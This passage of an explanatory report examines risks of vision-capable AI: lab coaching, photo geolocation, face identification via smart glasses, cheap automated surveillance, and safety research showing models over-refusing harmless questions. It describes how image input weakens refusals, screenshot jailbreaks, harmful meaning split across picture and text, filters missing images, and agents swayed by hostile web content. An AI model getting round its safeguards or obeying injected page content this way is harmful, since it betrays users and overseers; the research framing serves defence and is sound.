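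There is much less evidence that LabOS helps beginners. The system recorded experts doing an experiment that makes cells produce more of a certain protein, then guided junior scientists through the same work. Cong and colleagues report that the junior scientists achieved over 80% efficiency. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, the junior scientists had trained with LabOS for only a week, and Le Cong, who leads the Stanford group, couldn't tell their results from experts'.

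However, Cong helped create the system, and the paper reports no comparison group of junior scientists working without the glasses. Junior scientists in a Stanford laboratory also probably start with more skill than Active Site's novices did. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who wasn't involved, called the work promising but told Scientific American that the field needs common standards and validation.

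No published trial seems to have compared people using an AI assistant that can see images with people using the same assistant without sight. Newer benchmarks test a different part of the problem. BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, has AI agents interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and failed experiments. An AI must interpret such images well to be a good coach, but it might do so and still be unable to explain to a beginner what to do differently.

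### What a malicious user would need

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends that studies of training distinguish finishing a task with the glasses on from remembering the skill later, applying it to a new case and working without the glasses. All of these matter to a teacher, but a person trying to make a weapon may only need to finish the task once and can wear the glasses throughout. A result like the one from LabOS could therefore matter for assessing misuse even if the junior scientists didn't retain the skill.

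The ability to apply the skill to a new experiment is harder to do without. LabOS guided junior scientists through an experiment it had already recorded experts performing. Someone making a weapon is unlikely to have such a recording, so they'd need a model that can spot mistakes in unfamiliar work. However, harmless and dangerous experiments share many component skills, and a model could learn to coach those skills from ordinary teaching videos.

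A company that runs an AI on its own servers can refuse to coach a user through a dangerous experiment, and it can report the user. LabOS is open source, according to Scientific American, and its glasses can send video to a server in the user's own laboratory. If an open system like this came to work well for novices, no company would be able to see what they were doing.

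## Locating, identifying and watching people

People in the background of photographs or on street cameras usually haven't chosen to let an AI watch them, unlike someone who wears smart glasses at a laboratory bench. An AI that can see images or video may be able to work out where these people were, who they are or how they spend their days. A text-only model can do little of this until somebody describes the picture to it.

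In 2023 OpenAI treated locating people from photographs as a real risk of image input, unlike the weapons risks it put in a footnote. It tested whether GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken, and the model usually got no closer than the city. OpenAI thought this made it less likely that anyone could find a person's exact location with the model alone. Newer models can often locate a photograph much more precisely.

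### Clues in a street scene

Models use much the same clues as people who play GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a place in Google Street View and try to find it on a map. Plants and soil suggest a climate, architecture suggests a region, and writing on signs suggests a country. Shadows can sometimes indicate the hemisphere if the camera's direction is known, because outside the tropics the midday sun is in the south in the northern hemisphere and in the north in the southern one.

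*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) examined how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about where pictures were taken. For one picture, the model used words on signs to narrow the country to Indonesia or Malaysia, then used a place name, a railway company's logo and a distant monument to place the scene near Gambir Station in Jakarta. The model mentioned building style for 97% of the pictures, but it was most accurate when it had a station, bus stop or airport as a clue, and next most accurate with written text.

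Counting the information needed shows why. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and a circle with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3.14 of them. Picking the right circle takes

$$\log_2 \frac{1.49 \times 10^8}{3.14} \approx 25.5 \text{ bits}$$

If people drive on the left in a quarter of the possible places, noticing that they do gives 2 bits of information about the location. A readable station name can give all 25 bits needed to identify it.

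Models that guess where an image was taken tend to be either very accurate or far off. For every model Zhang and Cheng compared, the average error was well above the median because a few huge errors pulled it up. They point out that a model that recognises Spanish colonial architecture may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but is unlikely to guess somewhere 200 kilometres outside one of them.

### How close the guesses get

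Zhang and Cheng tested models on locating 300 Street View panoramas from the world's most populous cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% within one kilometre of the correct location and 81.7% within 25 kilometres. The conditions were favourable because each panorama showed all four directions and big cities have many signs.

In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let models turn and move for up to eight steps at 1,200 places in 100 cities. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1% of the time. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate GeoGuessr experience had a median error of 996 km and named the right city 7.1% of the time.

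When Gemini saw only four views from the starting point, it named the right city 39.5% of the time and its median error was 118.5 km. The drop in median error to 5 km when it could walk around overstates how much walking helped. Every place was within two miles of a city's listed coordinates, so naming the right city cuts the error to a few kilometres. A model that names the right city slightly more than half the time therefore has a small median error, however far off its other guesses are.

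Experts still do better. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave models 42 rounds from the finals of GeoGuessr's world championship. They scored each guess with an estimate of the game's own formula,

$$S(d) = 5000\, e^{-d/1492}$$

where $d$ is the error in kilometres. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km. The conditions differed, though. The finalists had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state the coordinates without a map.

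Opus 4.8 did better still when it could look around but not move, scoring 4,646 points, which corresponds to an error of about 110 km. So a strong model can learn a lot about its location from one spot. Models are less reliable at the level of detail a stalker would want. When Mao and colleagues asked for the name of a place, the five best models got the country right in 82–89% of cases but the street in only 27–45%.

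Accuracy on ordinary photographs varies with the collection and the model. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 25 models and four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling those on social media. On *Im2GPS3k*, a standard collection of ordinary photographs, GPT-5.2 placed 37.8% of the pictures within 25 km of where they were taken, according to *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen-3-VL-30B, which anyone can download, placed 36.4% within that distance. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best model in *GeoAgent*, placed only 20.7%. It placed 18.5% within 10 km but only 29.2% within 2,000 km, which suggests that it gave no usable answer for most of the pictures.

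A low score can mean that a model is reluctant to guess. On the 80 locations that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points because it often declined to guess, but it averaged 4,324 on the ones it answered. *GEO-Detective* (2025) reports that letting a model use tools and work in several steps cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half, so someone with bad intentions may be able to overcome that reluctance.

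Newer models aren't always better at working out where a photograph was taken. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how the investigative group Bellingcat repeated an earlier test in August 2025 using 20 of its own holiday photographs. Google's AI Mode did best, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a Ferris wheel behind a hotel on a Dutch beach. Most older models chose the wrong Dutch town, and GPT-5 Pro chose France. Most of the models made something up at least once, and even the best were sometimes confidently wrong.

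### From a photograph to an address

A stalker may already know the victim's city or neighbourhood. *GeoContext* (2026) tested how models use such knowledge by giving them a location hint that was a few kilometres off. At sites with legible text, a hint that was 3–6 km off led to a typical error of about 1 km. At sites without legible text, the models mostly repeated the hint. For hints up to 3 km off, the median answer was exactly as far from the truth as the hint was. A stalker could mistake a repeated hint for confirmation and turn up at a stranger's house.

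Victims also tend to post more than one picture. Suppose that each photograph someone takes near home has a 10% chance of containing a decisive clue, and that the chances are independent. After 20 photographs, the chance that at least one gives the place away is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Assuming independence is unrealistic if all 20 pictures show the same sofa. But people also post from their street, their gym and their children's school, and a model can go through hundreds of pictures, which a stalker would probably not have the patience to do. Zhang and Cheng also describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues with 50 very private selfies, in which OpenAI's o3 located people far more accurately than non-experts did.

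### Naming a face

A model can name a person from their face by itself only if it learned the face and the name together in training. That is likely for a film star but unlikely for most other people. Identifying a private person requires a face search.

Face-search software finds the face in a picture, crops it and turns it into a vector. It then compares this vector with those of the faces in its database and reports any that are close enough. This doesn't require a language model. Searching a larger database produces more false matches. Suppose that two different people's faces match by mistake once in a million comparisons. A search through the faces of 500 friends then produces a false match about once in 2,000 searches, while a search through a billion faces produces about 1,000 false matches each time. A general-purpose AI could help by reading the web pages behind those matches and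 discarding people of the wrong age or from the wrong city.

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse when a user uploads a photograph and asks who is in it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of such requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. The tests covered celebrities, politicians and, to represent private individuals, OpenAI employees. OpenAI had taught the model not to use its ability to identify people, but hadn't removed that ability. An appendix to GPT-4V's system card charts how well the model could name prominent people from a single picture, or pick out a person after seeing a reference photograph.

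A developer could try to remove a model's ability to identify people by keeping named faces out of the training data, so that the model has nothing to recall. If the model only refuses to identify someone, the knowledge remains in its weights. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined refusals of requests to locate photographs. Two reasoning models refused many requests for a photograph's coordinates, but produced more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning per query on average while refusing. How often they refused depended on how openly the user asked.

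Refusal rates also vary widely between developers. *MultiPriv* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 consistently refused to re-identify people, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, and most open models refused only occasionally. OpenAI's 98% figure therefore applies to only one product, and a stalker can use a model that refuses less often.

### Smart glasses

People usually notice when a stranger points a phone at them, but they may not notice glasses. In 2024 two Harvard students used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with the face-search service PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). GPT-4V's refusals would have made no difference, because the students used PimEyes to identify people. Meta responded that a small white light shows when the glasses are recording. But some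 buyers have modified their glasses to record people secretly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026).

Meta has also worked on face recognition. In February 2026 The New York Times, as summarised by MacRumors, described internal plans for a feature called Name Tag for its smart glasses. It might recognise people the wearer already knew through a Meta service, or strangers with public accounts on a site such as Instagram, but not just anyone. According to an internal memo, Meta would launch it in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other things. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, so the feature could reach many people quickly.

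In June WIRED found code for a facial recognition feature in Meta's AI app, which is on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that the code contained one model to detect faces, another to crop them and a third to turn them into biometric signatures for comparison with a database on the phone. The app would also have stored the faces it failed to recognise. Meta had first replied that "the feature does not exist". It removed nearly all of the code the day after WIRED's story appeared, and later called the feature "purely exploratory".

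In September a group of parents and children sued Meta, alleging that it had used their Facebook and Instagram photos to develop facial recognition for its smart glasses. Meta told WIRED that the suit has no merit, that it isn't building a universal database of faces and that it hasn't shipped anything to consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). Later that month Meta announced new glasses, including a $349 pair without cameras.

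### What blind users asked for

Privacy rules for faces also do harm, much of it to blind people. Testers of the Be My Eyes service repeatedly told its makers that they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around in public or in a mirror. One tester called it "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

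OpenAI hesitated because of privacy, the laws on images of faces and the danger of biased descriptions. It said it was designing the service to describe faces without naming anyone, and that it hoped someday to let blind users identify people too. Meta once planned to offer Name Tag first to people attending a conference for the blind, but never did. Blind people have a real need for such a feature, though a cynic could see Meta's plan as a way to win sympathy for a product with a much larger market.

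Software that tells a blind person which friend has just walked in needs to recognise perhaps a few hundred people, who could all agree to it beforehand. It doesn't need to name strangers or store their faces. Software limited in this way would meet much of the need with little loss of privacy for everyone else. It wouldn't let blind people recognise everyone a sighted person could, such as a politician across a room, and somebody would have to stop users from adding people without their consent.

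### When nobody has to watch

The world has more than a billion surveillance cameras, according to *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026). People can't watch them all. A single operator may have dozens of streams on screen, and attention drops fairly quickly, especially since hardly anything happens. Operators have therefore traditionally stored most footage and looked at it only after an incident. Cavasin, Brighente and Conti (2026) point out in *VESSI* that people still do this search mostly by hand, slowly and with mistakes. They propose a system in which vision-language models sort the footage first.

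A city with 10,000 cameras would produce 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching every stream would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would cost $3.6 million a day.

Now suppose that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. The input to one of the models that Mao and colleagues tested grew by about 800 tokens with each screenshot, so allow 1,000 tokens per frame to cover the instructions and a short reply. The total is

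$$10{,}000 \times 8{,}640 \times 1{,}000 = 8.64 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens a day}$$

Prices vary a lot between models. At assumed round prices of $0.10 per million tokens for a small model and $1 for a more capable one, the small model would cost $8,640 a day, which is less than a dollar per camera, and the more capable one would cost $86,400 a day.

The saving is much smaller in practice, because each operator watches several streams at once. If each watches 25, the city needs 1,200 operators, at $144,000 a day, and the more capable model saves only 40%. But the model checks every camera at the same rate all night, whereas a tired operator with 25 streams misses most of what happens. The city could also cut the bill by using simple software to discard frames in which nothing has moved.

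Sampling every ten seconds can miss brief events, such as two people exchanging a package in two seconds. People also have to check the alarms. If the model wrongly flags one frame in a thousand, it raises 86,400 false alarms a day. At one minute each, checking them takes 1,440 hours, or 180 people working eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than 30,000, but a city still needs people to act on what its cameras show.

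### Surveillance and power

Rulers have always needed a lot of people to watch a population. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of some 16 million. A regime has to recruit and pay such people, and they may still warn a friend, leak a file or stop turning up for work. If software did most of the watching, a small group could keep control with far fewer people on its side. It could also find its opponents as they began to organise. A group trying to seize power could use the same tools to follow the officials and officers most likely to resist.

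Governments can already track people without a general-purpose AI. Narrow vision systems match faces, read number plates and follow a person from one camera to the next, and a regime that also has everyone's phone records knows most of what it wants to know. Vision-language models add flexibility, because an operator can ask in ordinary words for everyone who stopped outside a certain office last week, or anyone handing out leaflets, without first training a detector. This matters, but the risk added by giving general-purpose models sight is smaller than the total risk of automated surveillance.

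Another reply is that whoever wants to watch people needs access to the cameras. Shops, transport agencies and householders own many of them, on separate systems, and the law can restrict who sees the footage and let people sue. According to The Next Web, the Massachusetts House of Representatives unanimously passed a privacy bill that includes a right to sue in June 2026, and a civil liberties campaigner cited Meta's face-recognition code as a reason for such laws.

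These limits hinder a group trying to take power much more than a government trying to keep it. Conspirators can't easily connect to 10,000 cameras without someone asking why. A government may already own the cameras, can order companies to hand over footage, and can change the law if it controls the legislature. It can also run an open model, so a developer's refusals wouldn't stop it.

Smart glasses could make it easier for governments to get images of people, because millions of wearers would carry cameras into places where no government has installed any. Much depends on whether the company that makes the glasses can see the pictures. Meta says it is adding protections that will prevent anyone, including Meta, from accessing people's data when they use certain AI features on its glasses. If these protections work, a government couldn't get that data by pressuring Meta, but they don't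 cover every feature.

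## Safety training and filters when inputs include images

Developers rely on refusals to keep people from using many of a model's dangerous abilities. GPT-4V, for example, refuses to name strangers in photos. Giving a model sight can weaken its refusals, even for requests that contain no picture, so the model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable.

### What visual training does to refusals

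Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured this on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a text model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They attached a vision encoder and trained the combined model on pictures paired with text, which also changed the language model's weights. To rule out harmful training data as the cause, they checked the data before training, using Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, for the text and a detector for unsafe images for the pictures. They discarded every example that either flagged.

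They then gave the model harmful requests from two collections, before and after the visual training, and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. For text-only requests, the share of harmful replies rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. For requests with pictures, it was 96.2%. The model's general language ability stayed about the same.

However, the original model refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. After visual training, it refused 19.6%. Some of the caution it lost may have been a crude habit of refusing any question that contained an alarming word.

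Lee and colleagues tried adding safety training that included images, either mixed in with the visual training or afterwards:

| Version of the model | Harmful replies, text only | Harmful replies, with images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before visual training | 10.4% | cannot take images | 68.0% |
| After visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety training mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
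| Safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Mixing in the safety training worked for images but did little for text. Safety training afterwards worked for both, but the model then refused needlessly even more often than the original model. Its average accuracy on three vision tests also fell from 64% to about 42%, though nearly all of that drop came from one test, where the score fell from 61% to 2%. That test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. The model was therefore probably refusing to answer, or answering in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, rather than seeing worse.

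To get both safety and vision, Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of two models. One was the version with safety training afterwards, and the other had received extra training in conversations about images:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safety}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

The merged model gave harmful replies about as rarely as the safety-trained model and kept most of the other model's visual ability. Merging also takes much less computation than retraining. However, Lee and colleagues chose the 0.4 setting using a score that didn't count needless refusals, the safety-trained model's main fault.

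Researchers also looked for the layers of the network where visual training weakens safety. Earlier work had found that layers 6 to 14 matter most for recognising and refusing harmful requests, and visual training considerably changed the model's internal state in those layers. Freezing them during the training reduced the loss of safety more than freezing other layers did. The benefit was mostly for text requests, presumably because the original model had only learned to refuse harmful requests in text.

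Further training, rather than the images themselves, may be what weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a text model often weakens its refusals too, and the main comparison here doesn't separate the two effects. A developer can avoid the problem for text requests by keeping the whole language model frozen, but according to Lee and colleagues, early models built this way were not as good with images.

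### A harmless picture and a harmless sentence

A model that still refuses every request it refused before it could take images can nevertheless respond unsafely when the text and image are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, a user might ask whether to do something with "this" when only the image shows what "this" is.

*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 400 requests that combine text with a picture, on subjects from self-harm to illegal drugs. It also tested them on a text-only version of each request that names what the picture shows. People judged the answers. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, answered unsafely 7.3% of the time with pictures and 2.5% without. GPT-4o answered unsafely 1.0% of the time either way, although it misunderstood more of the requests that had pictures.

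A larger test with newer models gives a similar result. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and compared responses to requests with pictures and text-only versions for 13 of them. Twelve of the 13 were less safe with the picture. Safety fell by an average of 6.8 percentage points, with changes ranging from a fall of 13.8 points for Ovis2.5-9B to a rise of 4.7 for MiniCPM-4.5. Qwen3-VL-8B's safety fell by only 0.2 points.

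The models also did badly on the text versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded safely to 54.9% of the requests with pictures and about 63% of those without, so most of its failures with pictures would probably have happened with text alone. The best score with pictures was 70.3%, from Qwen3-VL-8B.

All 13 models also refused more harmless requests when a picture was involved. The models seem to understand a request less well when part of it is in a picture, and so they answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. If pictures simply made models more permissive, needless refusals should have become rarer. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of pictures, because another AI wrote the text versions and may have stated the user's intention more plainly than the picture did.

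Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap in a pilot test for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The model they tested responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the words, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture. They then read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to have noticed the dangerous thing. In the other 63%, it had recognized what the picture showed but didn't treat it as a safety matter. Better vision alone would therefore fix only a minority of these failures.

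### Safe because it didn't understand

A model may give a harmless answer only because it can't understand the request. Röttger and colleagues call an answer "safe by accident" if it does no harm but shows no sign that the model recognised the danger. For example, the model may describe the picture, ask what the user means, or answer a different question. The table shows results for five of the ten models they tested in August 2024. The last column gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe, excluding those that were safe by accident.

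| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Unsafe share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM | 14.0% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7.3% | 53.0% | 16% |
| MiniCPM-2.6 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |

Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers at similar rates overall, but Qwen2-VL misunderstood or sidestepped more than half of the requests. On the rest, its rate of unsafe answers was about twice MiniCPM-2.6's. Better vision alone might well have made Qwen2-VL more dangerous. The last column is a rough guide, since the requests a model misunderstands may differ from the others, and some of the unsafe answers may also come from misunderstandings.

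This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the others. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 100,440 harmful requests in ten languages. On average, the models gave a harmful answer 47% of the time when the text stated the harm, but only 32% of the time when the harm was mainly in the image.

However, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model gains sight, because every request came with a picture and the two groups contained different requests. It also doesn't show that the models recognised harm better in pictures. The harmful share was only 21% with pictures without writing, but those are probably the hardest for a small model to interpret.

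The results by language support the same conclusion. The models were safer in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages when the harm was in the text, as one would expect if they had received more safety training in those two. But when the harm was in the image, they were slightly less safe in English and Chinese, where 34% of responses were harmful, compared with 32% in the other languages. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models connect words and pictures better in English and Chinese, and so are more likely to work out what the user wants and provide it.

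### Filters that miss what a picture shows

Many developers supplement a model's refusals with a filter, a separate program that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. If a harmless sentence comes with a picture that makes the request dangerous, a filter that reads only text checks the sentence but not the picture.

Filtering the answers solves part of this problem. Detailed instructions for making a weapon look much the same whether the user typed a question or sent a photo, so a text filter can still catch them. But if the answer is just "yes, go ahead", its text doesn't show what the model has approved. Text filters should therefore work better against the catastrophic harms in OpenAI's footnote than against everyday ones, where the danger often depends on the situation.

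The obvious remedy is a filter that can process images. Röttger and colleagues had eight systems that accept images sort the 4,000 answers from their study into safe and unsafe. People had judged about 180 of the answers unsafe. Of the three systems built for this job, Llama Guard 3 Vision found 20% of the unsafe answers, OpenAI's moderation service found 10%, and LlavaGuard found 5%. These three systems use their own definitions of harm, which only roughly match the study's, so part of the shortfall may be disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

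Two large general-purpose open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B, also found only 20% of the unsafe answers each. The three commercial models did better but raised many false alarms. Gemini 1.5 found 68% of the unsafe answers, and 53% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, so it would have caught about 120 unsafe answers and blocked about 110 safe ones. GPT-4o found 91%, but only 19% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, so it would have blocked about 700 safe answers to catch 165 unsafe ones. All these systems are from 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate.

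### What an agent takes in from a Web page

In the cases so far, the user chose the picture. An agent that works by looking at a screen also sees whatever other people have put in web pages, emails and advertisements. Some of those people may want the agent to do something its user never asked for.

The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence forces it to treat the instructions as orders and the page as information. Developers have to train it to make the distinction, and the training doesn't always work. Text-only agents have this weakness too, because they also read pages written by strangers. A model that can see images is more exposed because it also takes in content that exists only as pixels, which a text filter doesn't check.

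Images can also affect a model when nobody intends them to. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added images to text-only tasks and found that the models' answers were very sensitive to them, even when the images had nothing to do with the task. This may matter for screenshots of ordinary web pages, which can contain dozens of irrelevant images.

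A low failure rate may not be enough for an agent that works all day. Suppose that it resists hostile content 99% of the time and that each encounter is independent. After 100 encounters, the chance that it has given in at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

An attacker who finds an attack that works can put it on many pages, so the failures wouldn't be independent. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can do, for instance by making it ask the user before it spends money or sends a file. Such a limit works even when the model has been fooled, as long as separate software enforces it.

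### Sight, or safety training that lags behind it

If the weakness came from sight itself, it should be hard to remove without taking away the images. Xiao and colleagues removed much of it without retraining the model. They recorded the model's internal state on two groups of inputs: harmful requests in text, which it refused, and harmful combinations of text and image, which it didn't. They then subtracted one group's average from the other's:

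$$v = \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{combined}}$$

Adding $v$ to the model's internal state partway through the network makes the model more likely to refuse a request. Before adjustment, $v$ also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, so Xiao and colleagues adjusted it until it had little effect on those requests. The adjustment took about half an hour on four graphics processors.

On a test whose questions weren't used to find $v$, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. Its score on a general vision test hardly changed. This suggests the model already had most of what it needed to recognise the danger, but its safety training hadn't connected this to pictures. The method works only if the model already reliably refuses harmful requests in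 text.

The history of Alibaba's Qwen models also points to safety training. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 54% for Qwen2-VL to 47% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31% for Qwen3-VL. Most of the improvement was on harm stated in text:

| Generation | Harm stated in the text | Harm mainly in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 69.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.2% | 37.5% |
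| Qwen3-VL | 33.3% | 29.1% |

That would be expected if the developers had concentrated on text. The newer models probably also understand images better, which alone would raise the numbers in the last column. Their safety training may therefore have done more for images than the table shows.

Newer models still have trouble combining images and text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, trained a small classifier to tell from the internal state of Qwen3.5-9B whether an input was harmless, openly harmful or harmful only by implication. The classifier was right about 88% of the time. But when they removed the images from the implicitly harmful inputs, the average probability it gave to implied harm barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. Either the model was judging harm almost entirely by the text, or the wording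 of the test questions revealed the answer.

Making a model reason before it answers doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *CSR-Bench*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 58.9% of the dangerous requests, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary version. It also answered far more of the harmless ones (86.9%, compared with 63.1%), so it may have been less cautious overall. Training a model to reason specifically about safety looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues found that this made models about as safe as training them to refuse did, and reduced their usefulness less.

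The best commercial models come closest to being both helpful and safe. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.4% of the harmless requests in *CSR-Bench*, more than any other model, and responded safely to 66.6% of the dangerous ones, second only to Qwen3-VL-8B. It still responded unsafely to a third of the dangerous requests, though the test was designed to be hard.

Most of the weakness therefore seems to come from safety training that hasn't caught up with what models can see. A developer could fix much of it without removing image input, but a model is less safe until then, and people can download open models that nobody has fixed. Hostile content on Web pages is a more lasting problem, because an agent can't do its job without looking at content made by strangers.

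## Measuring the difference sight makes

Researchers found most of these weaknesses in models that people were already using. A developer deciding whether to add image input has to measure its effect on risk beforehand, and separate that effect from those of other differences between models.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4V

GPT-4V finished training in 2022, and OpenAI began giving outsiders access in March 2023. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried it through Be My Eyes until early August, and that group later grew into the thousands. They found that it could make basic errors with great confidence, such as describing a menu item that wasn't there. More than a thousand other early testers used the model over three months, and OpenAI studied samples of their requests to see how they used it to get medical advice, identify people and solve CAPTCHAs. Outside experts, known as red teamers,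 also looked for harmful or mistaken answers in their own fields. Those with medical training found that the model could confuse the left and right sides of a scan.

To check whether pictures could get round GPT-4's safety training, OpenAI reused its text tests. It replaced up to two words in each request about subjects such as self-harm and violence with "image synonyms", such as a picture of a knife for "kill". It also turned known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) into screenshots. With extra safety training and a separate refusal system, GPT-4V refused every prompt in a set of disallowed prompts shown as screenshots.

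Early users show how people use a feature without being told what to try, and experts notice mistakes that those users would miss. Replacing words with pictures in a request the model refuses shows whether it still refuses. This test can't reveal a new ability, because a picture of a knife gives the model no more information than the word "kill" it replaces. A test for new abilities needs pictures that contain something the user couldn't easily have typed.

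The red teamers gave GPT-4V such pictures, including chemical structures and diagrams from scientific papers. The system card reports examples of what the model got right and wrong, but not how often it would have succeeded without the picture. The testing didn't focus on weapons or self-replication. It could therefore have found an alarming answer in these areas by luck, but it couldn't have shown that image input made no meaningful difference to them.

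OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the same approach applied to speech. The company had synthetic voices read its text tests aloud, and GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in audio. OpenAI acknowledged three weaknesses. Some material, such as equations, converts badly to speech, so the conversion may cause a wrong answer. Scoring only the words of an answer misses problems in its sound, such as an unexpected voice. Synthetic speech also lacks the background noise of real conversations. Tests with images have similar problems, since a clear, well-lit photograph is easier to interpret than one a beginner takes while wearing gloves.

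### One model, three conditions

To find out what sight adds to an ability, an assessor can give one model the same tasks in three ways:

1. the question alone;
2. the question with a written description of the picture;
3. the question with the picture itself.

Write $s_0$, $s_d$ and $s_v$ for the share of tasks the model solves in each condition. The total effect of the picture then splits into two parts:

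$$s_v - s_0 = (s_d - s_0) + (s_v - s_d)$$

The first part, $s_d - s_0$, is the value of the information that somebody put into words. The second, $s_v - s_d$, is what the model gets from the picture beyond the description. If the second part is close to zero, someone with a text-only model could get the same help by typing a description, and image input only saves them that work.

How much an image helps depends on who would otherwise have to describe what it shows. An expert might write that a flask is cloudy in a way that suggests contamination, which practically answers the question. A beginner might write that the liquid looks a bit off, or not mention it. Testing a text-only model with the expert's description shows whether words can convey the information at all, and testing it with the beginner's shows what a real user would get. Both tests are worth running because sight may matter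 most to people who don't know what to describe.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, ran all three conditions on three small models. They were testing how well models spot everyday hazards, not whether they have dangerous abilities. In one example, a user asks whether a potted plant improves the room, and the photograph shows it on top of an air conditioner, where vibration could make it fall. These are the percentages of hazardous cases in which each model gave a suitable warning:

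| Model | Question alone | With description | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 24.5% | 36.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 22.0% | 18.5% | 28.5% |

The picture raised all three models' scores by 6.5 to 9.5 points. The descriptions had less consistent effects. Llama did better with them than with the pictures, while InternVL did worse with them than with neither. Going by the scores, there were about 200 hazardous cases, so InternVL's drop of 3.5 points amounts to only seven cases and could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the descriptions for all three models, and Lou and colleagues say that such captions often miss fine details. The gap between the last two columns therefore partly measures how good the descriptions were.

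### What models can do without the picture

The models in that test gave suitable warnings in nearly a quarter of cases without the pictures, even though people had checked that nobody could reasonably infer the danger from the words alone. An assessor who looked only at the scores with pictures would attribute those successes to sight.

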